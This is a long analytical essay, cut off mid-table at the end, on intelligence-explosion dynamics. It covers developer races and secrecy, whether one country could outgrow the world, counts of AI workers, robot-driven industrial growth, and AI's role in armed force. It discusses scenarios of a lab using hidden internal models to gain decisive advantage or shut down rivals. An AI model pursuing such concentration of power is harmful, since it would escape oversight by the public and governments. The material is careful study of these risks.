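Real developers do not follow identical paths, and they learn from each other. In a 2008 online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest (*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Leads grow when earlier wins bring in resources for later ones, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors share technical standards, and when firms need parts from each other.

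An AI company can turn a lead into more resources, because a better model earns more revenue, which buys more chips. It can also keep its best model for itself. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first, and that they could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. If a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and rivals then need three months to match it, the rivals are six months behind. The three months of private use raise the leader's advantage from a factor of 1.41 to 2 under exponential growth, and from 2 to 3 on the simple hyperbola with three months left.

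Selling access to a model conflicts with keeping it secret, because a model that nobody outside the company can use earns nothing. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) suggests that the choice depends on the speed of the feedback loop. If a discovery helps its owner only a little, selling it to many customers earns more than hoarding it, but an owner who could quickly turn it into an overwhelming advantage would not sell it at any price. Faster acceleration would therefore give companies more reason to keep secrets.

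Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes several ways a developer's knowledge reaches its competitors. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, included a graph showing that performance improved as the model did more computing before answering. In Forethought's view, the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Anyone who can buy access to a model can train another one on its outputs, and spies and hackers can steal secrets. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers.

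Forethought argues that these channels matter but doesn't measure them, and their speed matters as much as their number. If copying always takes three months, rivals stay three months behind, which is the delay in the table. Copying that keeps rivals close today could leave them far behind during an intelligence explosion, unless AI also speeds up the copying.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

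Hanson accepted that AI could transform the economy. He thought past trends suggested that, within the next century, world growth might become a hundred or a thousand times faster over a few years. But he disputed that this could happen inside a single project. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", with "fast" meaning weeks or hours. The quoted definition appears in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

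Hanson used the example of Douglas Engelbart to argue that one developer was unlikely to pull ahead of all the others. Engelbart, an American engineer, proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build better ones still. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. He understood one of the century's most powerful inventions years before almost everyone else and had a team dedicated to self-improvement, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

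Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way. Its progress would come mostly from "content", the many small parts and pieces of knowledge in a system, which developers could trade. The whole industry might then grow very quickly, but no project would get far ahead. To do that, a lone project would need a series of deep insights into the overall design, or "architecture". Even 20 such insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would multiply it only about a million times, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough. In about nine years as an AI researcher, he had mostly seen variations on a few old designs.

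Yudkowsky replied that trade between minds is harder than trade between firms. Two AI systems that see an apple for the first time may form concepts so different that neither can use the other's. An AI system can change its own code far more easily than it can adapt the change for a system built differently. Once it understood AI research as well as its programmers did, it could improve the abilities it used to make improvements, and the gains would stay inside it, whereas Engelbart's tools did not improve the brains of the people using them.

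*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* compares nations with species. The leading economy doesn't pull steadily away from the others, because its knowledge crosses borders. When the paper was written, China was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia at 3 per cent, largely because China could adopt technology that already existed. But the ancestors of humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements could not spread to another species. Yudkowsky argued that if AI systems were as separate as species, a lead of only seven days could become large enough for the leader to shut down its competitors.

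Current AI development supports Hanson's position on trade. Nearly all of today's language models use the transformer, and a company can train its model on the outputs of another company's model without understanding how that model works inside. Earlier, open-source chess programs had improved faster because their programmers shared algorithms, and by 2013 Yudkowsky no longer found Hanson's scenario completely unthinkable.

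Yudkowsky's prediction about secrecy looks better. He expected that there would be few leading projects and that they would withhold much of their research, as Anthropic did with its redactions in METR's report. His main claim remains untested because it concerns AI systems that can do AI research without people. Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about such systems because, as Yudkowsky argued, people had to do the thinking at every round.

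### When the whole field speeds up together

Both men assumed that an explosion inside one project would favour that project, and that an explosion shared among developers would keep them closer together. A recent model describes an intermediate case, in which developers can jointly set off an explosion that none of them could produce alone.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it means how many people each patient infects. In AI research, it measures how much further improvement each improvement brings about, after allowing for research getting harder:

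R = gain in research productivity that reaches the next system / rate at which research gets harder

Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. An improvement counts only if it survives testing, training and deployment and becomes part of the company's next model.

With several developers, R has to include what they learn from each other. Take two companies that each have an R of 0.8. If neither learned from the other, an improvement of 1 at either company would lead to 0.8 in the next cycle, then 0.64, and eventually fade away. Now suppose each improvement at one company also produces an improvement 0.3 times as large at the other. An improvement of 1 at the first company then leads to 0.8 there and 0.3 at the second, for a total of 1.1, and the total in the following cycle is 1.21. Progress across the two companies therefore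 amplifies itself, although it would not at either company alone.

Burtsev puts these numbers into a matrix, with each developer's own R on the diagonal and the transfers in the other entries. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the factor by which improvements eventually multiply each cycle, and the field amplifies itself when this factor is above 1. Here it is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1.

Burtsev also simulated three ways of organising the field. General AI and superintelligence are points half and four-fifths of the way to an assumed limit on capability:

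| | Closed companies | Open exchange | Rival blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Delay before an improvement helps research | 3.6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Years until general AI | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Further years until superintelligence | 6.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

Open exchange has the least research effort but the shortest final stage. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate different mechanisms, and nobody has measured how strongly improvements at one AI company help another, so the dates are not forecasts. Effort, delay and sharing all change between the scenarios, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from openness.

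The idea itself doesn't depend on those inputs, and it implies that secrecy can hurt a leader. If the first company in the example stops its rival from learning anything from it but continues to learn from the rival, the largest eigenvalue falls to 0.8. The leader may move further ahead for a while, but it can no longer learn from the rival's refinements of its own improvements, and the acceleration fades at both companies.

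Once the leader's own R passes 1, it can keep accelerating without anyone's help, and secrecy then mostly holds back its rivals. In these terms, Hanson expected the field as a whole to pass the threshold while every developer stayed below it, and Yudkowsky expected one developer to pass it first. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's help is still below the threshold, which fits Hanson's case for now.

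### The race in autumn 2026

If leads in AI were already compounding, the same company should stay in front by a growing margin. The public rankings from autumn 2026 show a much closer race.

In late September, Google caught up with OpenAI in a single release. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave the new Google model 53 points on its index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model above its lighter Flash class, released more than seven months earlier, scored only 30. Its best recent Flash model scored 12 points less than Argon.

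On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58 points, GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Google's Argon at 50. The next day, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put another Google model first with 59. Anthropic's model still led by 62 to 59 on a separate index of coding agents.

Such small differences depend heavily on what the tests measure. Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied on the old index and scored seven points apart on the new one, although neither model had changed.

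User votes produce yet another ranking. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on rankings from the testing platform Arena, lists Google models in the top three places in late November. Meta was fourth, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh. Voters do not know which model wrote each answer, and the scores work like chess ratings. Carbon's 1,527 points against 1,503 for Fable 5.2 would mean that users preferred Carbon's answer about 53 per cent of the time. The votes measure which answers people like, which is a poor guide to which developer has the best automated researcher.

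The rankings are strong evidence that no company already has a runaway lead in the models it offers to others, but weaker evidence about the models companies keep to themselves. Argon and Carbon were available only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested them, and companies may have been using better systems internally. Google's sudden return could mean that a company can catch up very quickly, or that Google was never as far behind as its public models suggested.

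Open-weight models are a harder test for diffusion, because their developers release the trained numbers, or weights, for anyone to run and modify. The best of them on the new index, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46, 12 points behind the leader, although its weights were not yet out. On the old index, the gap was 3 points. Artificial Analysis had moved most of the index to private test questions or answers, so the gap may have widened because open models had become better at well-known tests than at unfamiliar work. The change in tests could also have favoured the leading companies for other reasons.

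On Arena, the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, ranked 22nd with 1,488 points. Users would still prefer its answer to Carbon's about 44 per cent of the time. Together, the results suggest that followers can come close on everyday questions but remain well behind on difficult research and programming tasks. The Arena scores therefore understate how much the gap matters for an intelligence explosion, because research and programming drive the loop.

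### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country has resources that a company lacks, and a lead in software could help it build a lead in the whole economy. Forethought considers whether a country could come to dominate the world this way without attacking anyone. It assumes that AI eventually automates mental and physical work. Output could then pay for more AI systems and robots, which would produce still more output, and growth would keep accelerating. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much.

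When all countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and it would remain so. Under hyperbolic growth, a larger economy grows faster because it has more output to reinvest:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. American output would be 15 times Britain's by the time it had doubled, and 71 times Britain's by the time it had grown tenfold. The curve is the same simple hyperbola as in the example of the two developers. The smaller economy is at an earlier point on it, and the ratio of the larger to the smaller rises as the larger one nears the vertical part.

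Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world alone, a country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output at the start, which the United States and its allies already produce together. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. America's share is already too large to rise that much, but Forethought thinks a comparable shift would bring it to about 70 per cent.

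No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on specialised suppliers in several countries. Forethought answers that a leader might accept a temporary loss. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

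Forethought sees copying as a more serious obstacle. It imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build advanced robots in their existing factories. American companies would compete to sell this help, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. The robots in Germany could then build more robots, and German engineers could take them apart. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

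It describes the most likely version as an extension of the present export controls on AI chips, with the United States and its allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries. Chip controls suit this purpose because a rival can copy an algorithm but still needs physical chips to run it. A gap in chips also multiplies a gap in software. If software efficiency doubles every six months, a country with half the leader's chips and software three months behind could run only about 35 per cent as many AI researchers as the leader (0.5 × 0.71).

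A bloc that outgrew its rivals might split. If 51 of 100 equal members could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to take part. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

Forethought calls its conclusions tentative and sets aside how other countries would react, including by military means. Its argument also requires extremely fast growth, with output eventually doubling every couple of years or less. Robots and factories would have to multiply at that pace, which takes far more than better software. Forethought thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though it finds even that outcome "strikingly plausible". A company would start with a much smaller share of the world's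 output and would need its government's cooperation to keep its technology from spreading.

### How delays and limits affect a lead

If the leading developer stops for six weeks while a rival three months behind continues, its lead halves to six weeks. Under exponential growth with a six-month doubling time, the leader's advantage falls from 1.41 times to 1.19 times. On the simple hyperbola with three months left, it falls from 2 times to 1.5 times. If both stop for six weeks, the delay between them and the ratio stay the same, but governments and safety researchers gain six weeks.

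A company could also keep building new models but wait before using them for research. With a two-week wait, a round of 13 weeks would take at most 15, because researchers could still use the previous model in the meantime. If only the leader waited, it would lose up to two weeks per round, so a three-month lead would last at least six rounds. The same wait would matter much more in a fast explosion, where it could halve the pace if a round took only two weeks.

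Ord also mentions limiting how much capabilities may rise each month and requiring pauses at certain levels of capability. A monthly limit would cap the advantage that a lead in time could give. If the limit were 10 per cent, a three-month lead could never amount to more than a 33 per cent advantage. A pause at a fixed level would let rivals catch up if everyone had to wait there until the same date. But if each developer had to wait three months after reaching that level, the leader would also resume first and keep its lead.

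All of these measures depend on knowing what companies do with unreleased models. A rule that applied only to public releases would let the leading developer continue its research in private, and could widen its lead by delaying rivals' chance to copy its work.

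## Human numbers as a limit on labour

Every group in history has been limited by how many people it could call on. A person takes about two decades to raise and train, and works at roughly one speed. An experienced chip designer cannot copy their skill into a newcomer's head, so a company that wants ten more designers has to train them for years or hire them away from someone else. Better tools and organisation help, but the number of people who can think about a problem grows slowly. AI that could do their work would remove this limit, though other limits would then apply.

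### Population and invention

The economist Michael Kremer tried to measure how much numbers matter. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) starts from the fact that an idea does not run out when more people use it. The wheel costs the same to invent whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them:

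growth rate of technology = g × population

Here g is research productivity per person. This is Jones's equation under its most generous assumptions, that researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1) and that ideas never get harder to find (β = 0).

Kremer also assumes that for most of history, better technology led to more people, not richer ones. Population then grows in step with technology, so its growth rate should rise in proportion to its size. The estimates for early periods are rough, but they broadly fit:

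| Year | World population | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

From 10,000 BC to 1960, the population grew about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold.

Kremer also looked for a natural experiment, because two things that rise together need not cause each other. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from one another. By 1500, their technology ranked in exactly the order of their size. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, which had cities and elaborate calendars. Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had neither of these and had lost the ability to make bone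 tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate and soil. Kremer's simplest model, adjusted to fit the Old World, predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500. The real figure was about 0.36, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size.

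In Kremer's model, a group's level of technology depends on how many people's ideas reach it, so large countries need not be more advanced than the small ones they trade with. Belgium is rich because it can use what the rest of the world invents. Because ideas spread between groups, it has been hard for any one group to out-invent everyone else for long.

If population had kept following Kremer's equation, it would have become infinite at a definite date. Instead, people grew richer and had fewer children, and population growth slowed. An AI company would have no such reason to stop adding AI researchers if each one earned more than it cost to run.

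### Counting AI workers

A trained AI model is a file that can be copied, so once one copy can repair a failed training run, every other copy can too. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that new copies can also start with the same background information and share code and experiment logs, without years of education.

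Chan and colleagues estimated the number of AI workers at about 20 million, give or take a factor of ten. They divided OpenAI's daily total, which they put at ten trillion tokens, by 500,000 tokens for a day's research.

Their method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which starts from about 19 trillion tokens a day and converts them into workers in two ways:

| Basis for a day's work | Tokens per workday | AI workers |
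|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought, 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| What GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

Combining the two gives a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000.

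The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Even 2 million AI researchers would outnumber them by hundreds to one, and the brain-based figure would still far exceed their number.

However, the count covers all the chips that OpenAI uses to run models, most of which serve paying customers. It also treats tokens as work, which OpenAI's experience gives reason to doubt. The median researcher there used more than $600 of AI a day in August 2026. At $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI assumes for GPT-5, $600 would buy 60 million tokens, or 120 researcher-days by Chan and colleagues' conversion. Newer models may cost more, and some of the money pays for models to read text, but even a tenth of this amount would be equivalent to 12 full-time assistants for the median researcher. OpenAI does not expect its overall progress to keep up with measures like this, because people still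 have to steer the agents and choose what they work on.

How fast the number could grow matters at least as much as its size. The United States took seven decades to increase its researchers a hundredfold, doubling them about every ten and a half years. If AI systems became 2.5 times as efficient each year, Tadepalli's central estimate, the same chips could run a hundred times as many in five years. If the company's chips also grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI computing capacity has, the hundredfold increase would take a little over two years.

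It could also be faster. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Some of that fall came from better chips, and reaching a fixed test score is much easier than doing expert research.

Seven million AI workers would be an enormous research staff but a small addition to the world economy. Epoch AI notes that the world's working population is about a hundred times larger, so a workforce of that size would be too small to cause explosive economic growth. AI labour could therefore transform AI research years before there was enough of it to transform the rest of the economy.

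### Are many copies worth as much as many people?

A second researcher who has the same idea as the first adds almost nothing, much like a second copy of a research paper. Trammell suggests that copies of a model would share the same biases, even if each were as clever as Einstein, and that a hundred Einsteins might therefore have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

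Present models repeat themselves. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) describes how a model asked for new fitness products in a hundred separate sessions keeps returning to the same needs and kinds of product. Ideas from separate sessions tend to be less varied than ideas from separate people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared answers to the same prompts in several languages. One model's answers had an average similarity of 0.857, where 1 is the maximum, against 0.657 for answers by different people.

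The evidence that models give similar answers is weaker than some headlines suggest. A well-known 2025 paper asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and found just two main clusters of answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) tested twelve prompts and found that the one about time gave some of the least varied answers. The 2025 paper also didn't measure how varied people's answers were. The two studies that compared models with people still found less variety among the models' answers, but coming up with metaphors and product ideas is very different from doing research.

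Technical tasks that are scored automatically are a closer test. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), up to 100 copies of a fairly small model each worked for 12 hours on the same problem, such as speeding up a program for AI chips or writing a formal mathematical proof. Only the best result counted. On each of the 12 tasks, 50 copies achieved at least 81 per cent of the improvement that 100 did.

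A simple formula explains why the gains shrink so fast. If the scores of N independent agents follow a bell curve, then for large N:

expected best score ≈ average + spread × √(2 ln N)

The square root is about 3.0 for 100 agents and 5.8 for 20 million. A workforce 200,000 times as large would therefore less than double the benefit of picking the best attempt.

How the agents were organised made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues put the agents into ten teams of ten, whose members could read each other's notes, the best team scored on average 27 per cent higher than the best of 100 separate agents. A single team of 100 did worse than the ten small teams on all four tasks where the researchers tried it, and the small teams did worse when a manager assigned the work.

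Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found that agents also get stuck on their earlier work. They made smaller changes and reasoned less as their sessions grew longer. On the task most like AI research, improving a script that trains a small language model, four agents working separately did no better than one agent with the same total budget. Four agents did better when they shared their work and periodically erased everything except their best solution. On a programming-contest problem, a team that had stopped improving gained 9.2 per cent after such a reset, compared with 1.4 per cent when it carried on without one.

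All these agents worked on one problem at a time, which is the worst case for copies. A research programme contains thousands of problems, and copies that work on different ones duplicate much less of each other's work. The models were also small or cheap, and simple changes to how the agents worked brought large gains. Trammell expects developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones, since a neural network is much easier to alter than a brain.

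He concludes that an intelligence explosion depends on how fast companies get better at dividing research into useful parts and recombining the results. If that ability grows as fast as the AI workforce, the usual calculations hold. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it grows more slowly than the technology, automation may raise the growth rate of AI without making it keep accelerating. Hardly anyone has measured how fast this ability grows. Until someone does, the number of AI workers is a reasonable guide to how they would handle jobs that split easily, such as checking a million files of code, but a poor guide to how soon they would solve one hard problem.

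### Chips, power and money

AI workers do not need schooling, but running them takes chips that their experiments also need. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, and used 44 per cent of them to run models. Running models on all of them would allow at most 2.3 times as many AI workers and leave no chips for experiments.

Chips are scarce enough that they rarely stay idle. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run its Astra model, and over the following week the number of chips allocated to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity.

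Electricity is a problem mainly because data centres need so much of it in one place. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes sites with over a million chips that need more than a gigawatt, or very roughly a kilowatt per chip. At that rate, the 480,000 chips behind the estimate of 7 million workers would use about 70 watts per worker, and a one-gigawatt data centre could run nearly 15 million such workers.

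Building a large AI data centre usually takes one to three years. The Colossus supercomputer, which needs about 300 megawatts, took only 122 days, but Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, is likely to take four or five years. New chip factories also take years. These delays are long for a software company, but a country that wanted 15 million more human researchers would have to wait two decades for more children to grow up, and most of those children would choose other careers.

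According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and the infrastructure around them between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would pass $2 trillion a year by late 2029, so either growth will slow or AI will have to generate far more revenue than it does now. A company's supply of AI labour then depends on its revenue and its investors, much as its supply of human labour always has.

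### AI directing human hands

Software alone cannot do physical work such as pouring concrete. Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for the growth in physical production that could follow advanced AI, and expects it to have three stages. At first, AI directs human workers. Then robots take over the physical work and build more robots. Eventually, much smaller machines might copy themselves as fast as living things do.

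In the first stage, AI does the planning, design and management while people do the manual work. A warehouse worker with a headset might assemble an unfamiliar machine by following an AI system's instructions. Output rises because fewer people wait for decisions or make mistakes, but the number of workers stays the same. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, expects that more people might work in factories during this period, because investors would compete for construction workers and machinery.

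Robots are still too few to make much difference. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated production in 2025 and the recent trend:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

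The trend for humanoids is the least reliable. They started from almost nothing, and most buyers want them for research or marketing because they can't yet do much useful work.

Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual jobs at the end of 2027, with people still running the factories. Sudden demand has sped up other industries before. During the Second World War, the United States built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, which took four years. For robots, the main delays would be these:

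- **Factories:** A new one takes six to nine months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months.
- **Gears:** A humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, which turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Using the whole world supply would allow only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

There are enough workers to mass-produce humanoid robots. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Around 40,000 people could build those factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Cameras, batteries and bearings are also plentiful.

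Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if gear production expands quickly, and more than 15 million unlikely. If each robot worked day and night at a person's pace, 10 million would do the work of about 42 million people on a 40-hour week. Billions of people do physical work, so the robots built in the first few years of mass production would not replace most of them.

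### Robots building robots

Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help make more robots, and these could make growth explosive. If $100 worth of machines, including the robots that operate them, could produce another $100 worth in a year, the stock would double every year as long as the owners reinvested everything. Doubling the stock every year would be pointless today, because nobody would be available to operate most of the new machines.

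A real economy needs hundreds of products in the right proportions, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which all of them can grow together. Binder applied his method to American government tables from 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With free human-level AI labour and no new technology, he found that physical output could double about once a year. These are his results under different assumptions:

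| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All spare output reinvested | about 1 year |
| Construction delays included | well under 2 years |
| Only half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | closer to 2 years |

The cost of robots hardly affects the speed of growth, because robots make up a small part of output. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, growth would be almost as fast.

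Growth would start slowly, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

Owners would have a strong reason to invest. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30 of human labour every hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a price of $100,000 and a lower return, and still finds a payback time of under six months. Outside investors would add money, so robots could multiply faster than their earnings alone would allow. Only the first owners would earn these returns, because wages for physical work would fall as robots became common, and so would the income from each new robot.

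Some living things, which are machines of a kind, copy themselves much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if useful robots could reproduce as fast as fruit flies, industry might grow at a similar rate, doubling in days instead of months. Engineers could even do better than evolution, which cannot favour a change that is a disadvantage at first but allows faster growth later. But a factory has a harder task than a fruit fly, because it starts with ore rather than ripe fruit. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose machine that copies itself from raw materials at anything like this speed, so this last stage is speculation, whereas yearly doubling at least rests on a calculation based on real industries.

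### Objections to an industrial explosion

Binder assumes that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because animators and mechanical engineers already need to understand space, movement and physical forces. He notes that people have done skilled physical work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, so the missing part has been the control, not the hardware. The argument is good for excavators and cranes, which already have human operators in a cab, but less convincing for work that depends on touch, such as threading cables inside a wall. He also says that current AI is not close to this level and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

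Factories need raw materials and thousands of specialised parts, and shortages of either could limit growth. Binder replies that mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would do little harm. Cheap oil would run out, but gas, coal, solar and nuclear power could replace it. This reply deals with materials better than with parts. Even dividing the economy into 402 industries is too coarse to reveal a shortage of one kind of gear, and Denain and Rivière found such a shortage when they examined robots part by part. These shortages usually last a few years, until someone builds another factory, so they are more likely to delay growth than to prevent it.

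Binder's estimate of a doubling time well under two years already includes delays in building robot factories. The estimate is compatible with factories that take six to nine months to build, but doubling that quickly would be very difficult where a new plant takes two years and its power station takes longer.

One objection is that even superhuman AI would have to wait for the results of slow experiments. Binder answers that his calculation needs no discoveries, since the economy grows by making more of what it already makes. That is true once capable robots exist, but developers first have to make them reliable by testing them on real building sites and factory floors. The much faster machines of the last stage would also need a great deal of new science.

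Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or about four doublings, before it ran short of workers, because people doing the other 19 tasks could move to that one. They would need the right skills, though, and retraining people takes far longer than copying software.

Planning rules, safety tests and environmental permits can all delay a factory. Binder thinks they would slow growth but not stop it, because the profits would be enormous and investors would move to whichever state or country allowed the robots. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, describes roughly yearly doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. He may underestimate how much a few governments could do together. A permissive country would still need advanced chips, which depend on suppliers in a handful of places, and for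 some years it would probably also need Chinese gears and motors. But governments that withheld these supplies would have to keep turning down very large profits, and Binder is probably right that the temptation would grow with every year of faster growth elsewhere.

Of these objections, the ones about parts and construction have the most evidence, and they concern the first few years. They make it unlikely that a company with superhuman software could use it to build a dominant industrial base within months. They give much less reason to expect ordinary growth ten years after robots become as capable as human workers.

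### The economic record to late 2026

According to Chan and colleagues, the leading AI companies are investing more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The AI boom adds less to American output than these companies spend, because GDP excludes imports and the most advanced chips come mostly from Taiwan.

An industrial explosion would eventually raise output per worker enormously. Over the long run, output per hour in American businesses has grown by about 2.1 per cent a year, which doubles it every 33 years. In August 2026, Binder still put the doubling time of physical output at a few decades. A widely cited forecast by a Nobel laureate put AI's contribution to American GDP at about 1 per cent over ten years, and Binder criticises it for in effect assuming that AI would stay at its 2023 level. Slow growth so far is also consistent with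 Binder's argument, which depends on AI and robots that do not exist yet.

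## Human numbers as a limit on weapons and force

Rulers have always needed many people to fight for them, because nobody is strong enough to subdue a country alone. Thomas Hobbes built his theory of government on this fact in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people differ in strength and cleverness, but that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Since nobody is strong enough to be safe alone, everyone has a reason to accept a government that protects them all.

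In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "approximate equality" for the fact that nobody can dominate other people for long without help, if only because "even the strongest must sleep at times". Hart thought this fact showed better than any other why people need laws that limit everyone's freedom to attack each other. Equality also makes punishment possible, because the people who keep the rules can usually overpower those who break them.

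People might not have been approximately equal. If some were immensely stronger than the rest and needed less sleep, Hart wrote, they would have much to gain from aggression and little from compromise. The weak would have to submit on whatever terms they could get, and several strong men might fight each other for control. Hart saw something similar among states, which differ so much in strength that international law had never restrained the powerful on matters they considered vital. He left open whether atomic weapons would make states more equal.

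AI systems would resemble Hart's exceptional people in some ways. They don't sleep, and a company could run millions of copies. But software needs machines or people to act for it, so its effect on approximate equality depends on how many of the jobs needed for armed force it could do.

### Building weapons, using them and obeying orders

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed far more construction workers and plant operators than physicists. At its peak in June 1944 it had about 129,000 workers, of whom 84,500 worked in construction and 40,500 operated the plants. More than 90 per cent of the money went on building those plants and producing the material for the bombs.

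Even if AI had done all the science, the United States would still have needed most of those workers. It might have needed fewer plants, because the project paid for several production methods at once without knowing which would succeed. Better predictions can therefore reduce physical work as well as thinking. But the remaining plants would still have had to be built, and construction was a large part of why the project took about three years.

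Armed forces also need people to use weapons, and many more to repair, transport and supply them. AI could take over piloting sooner than most of the support work. Factories make about a thousand drones for every humanoid robot, so there are far more machines that AI could fly than machines it could use for repairs.

Finally, leaders who want to use force need soldiers to obey them. The leaders of the August 1991 coup in Moscow included the heads of the army, the police and the KGB, so they had plenty of weapons and people trained to use them. But too few of those people were willing to do so. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

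| What armed force requires | What AI could take over | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Most calculation, simulation and planning | Testing real prototypes |
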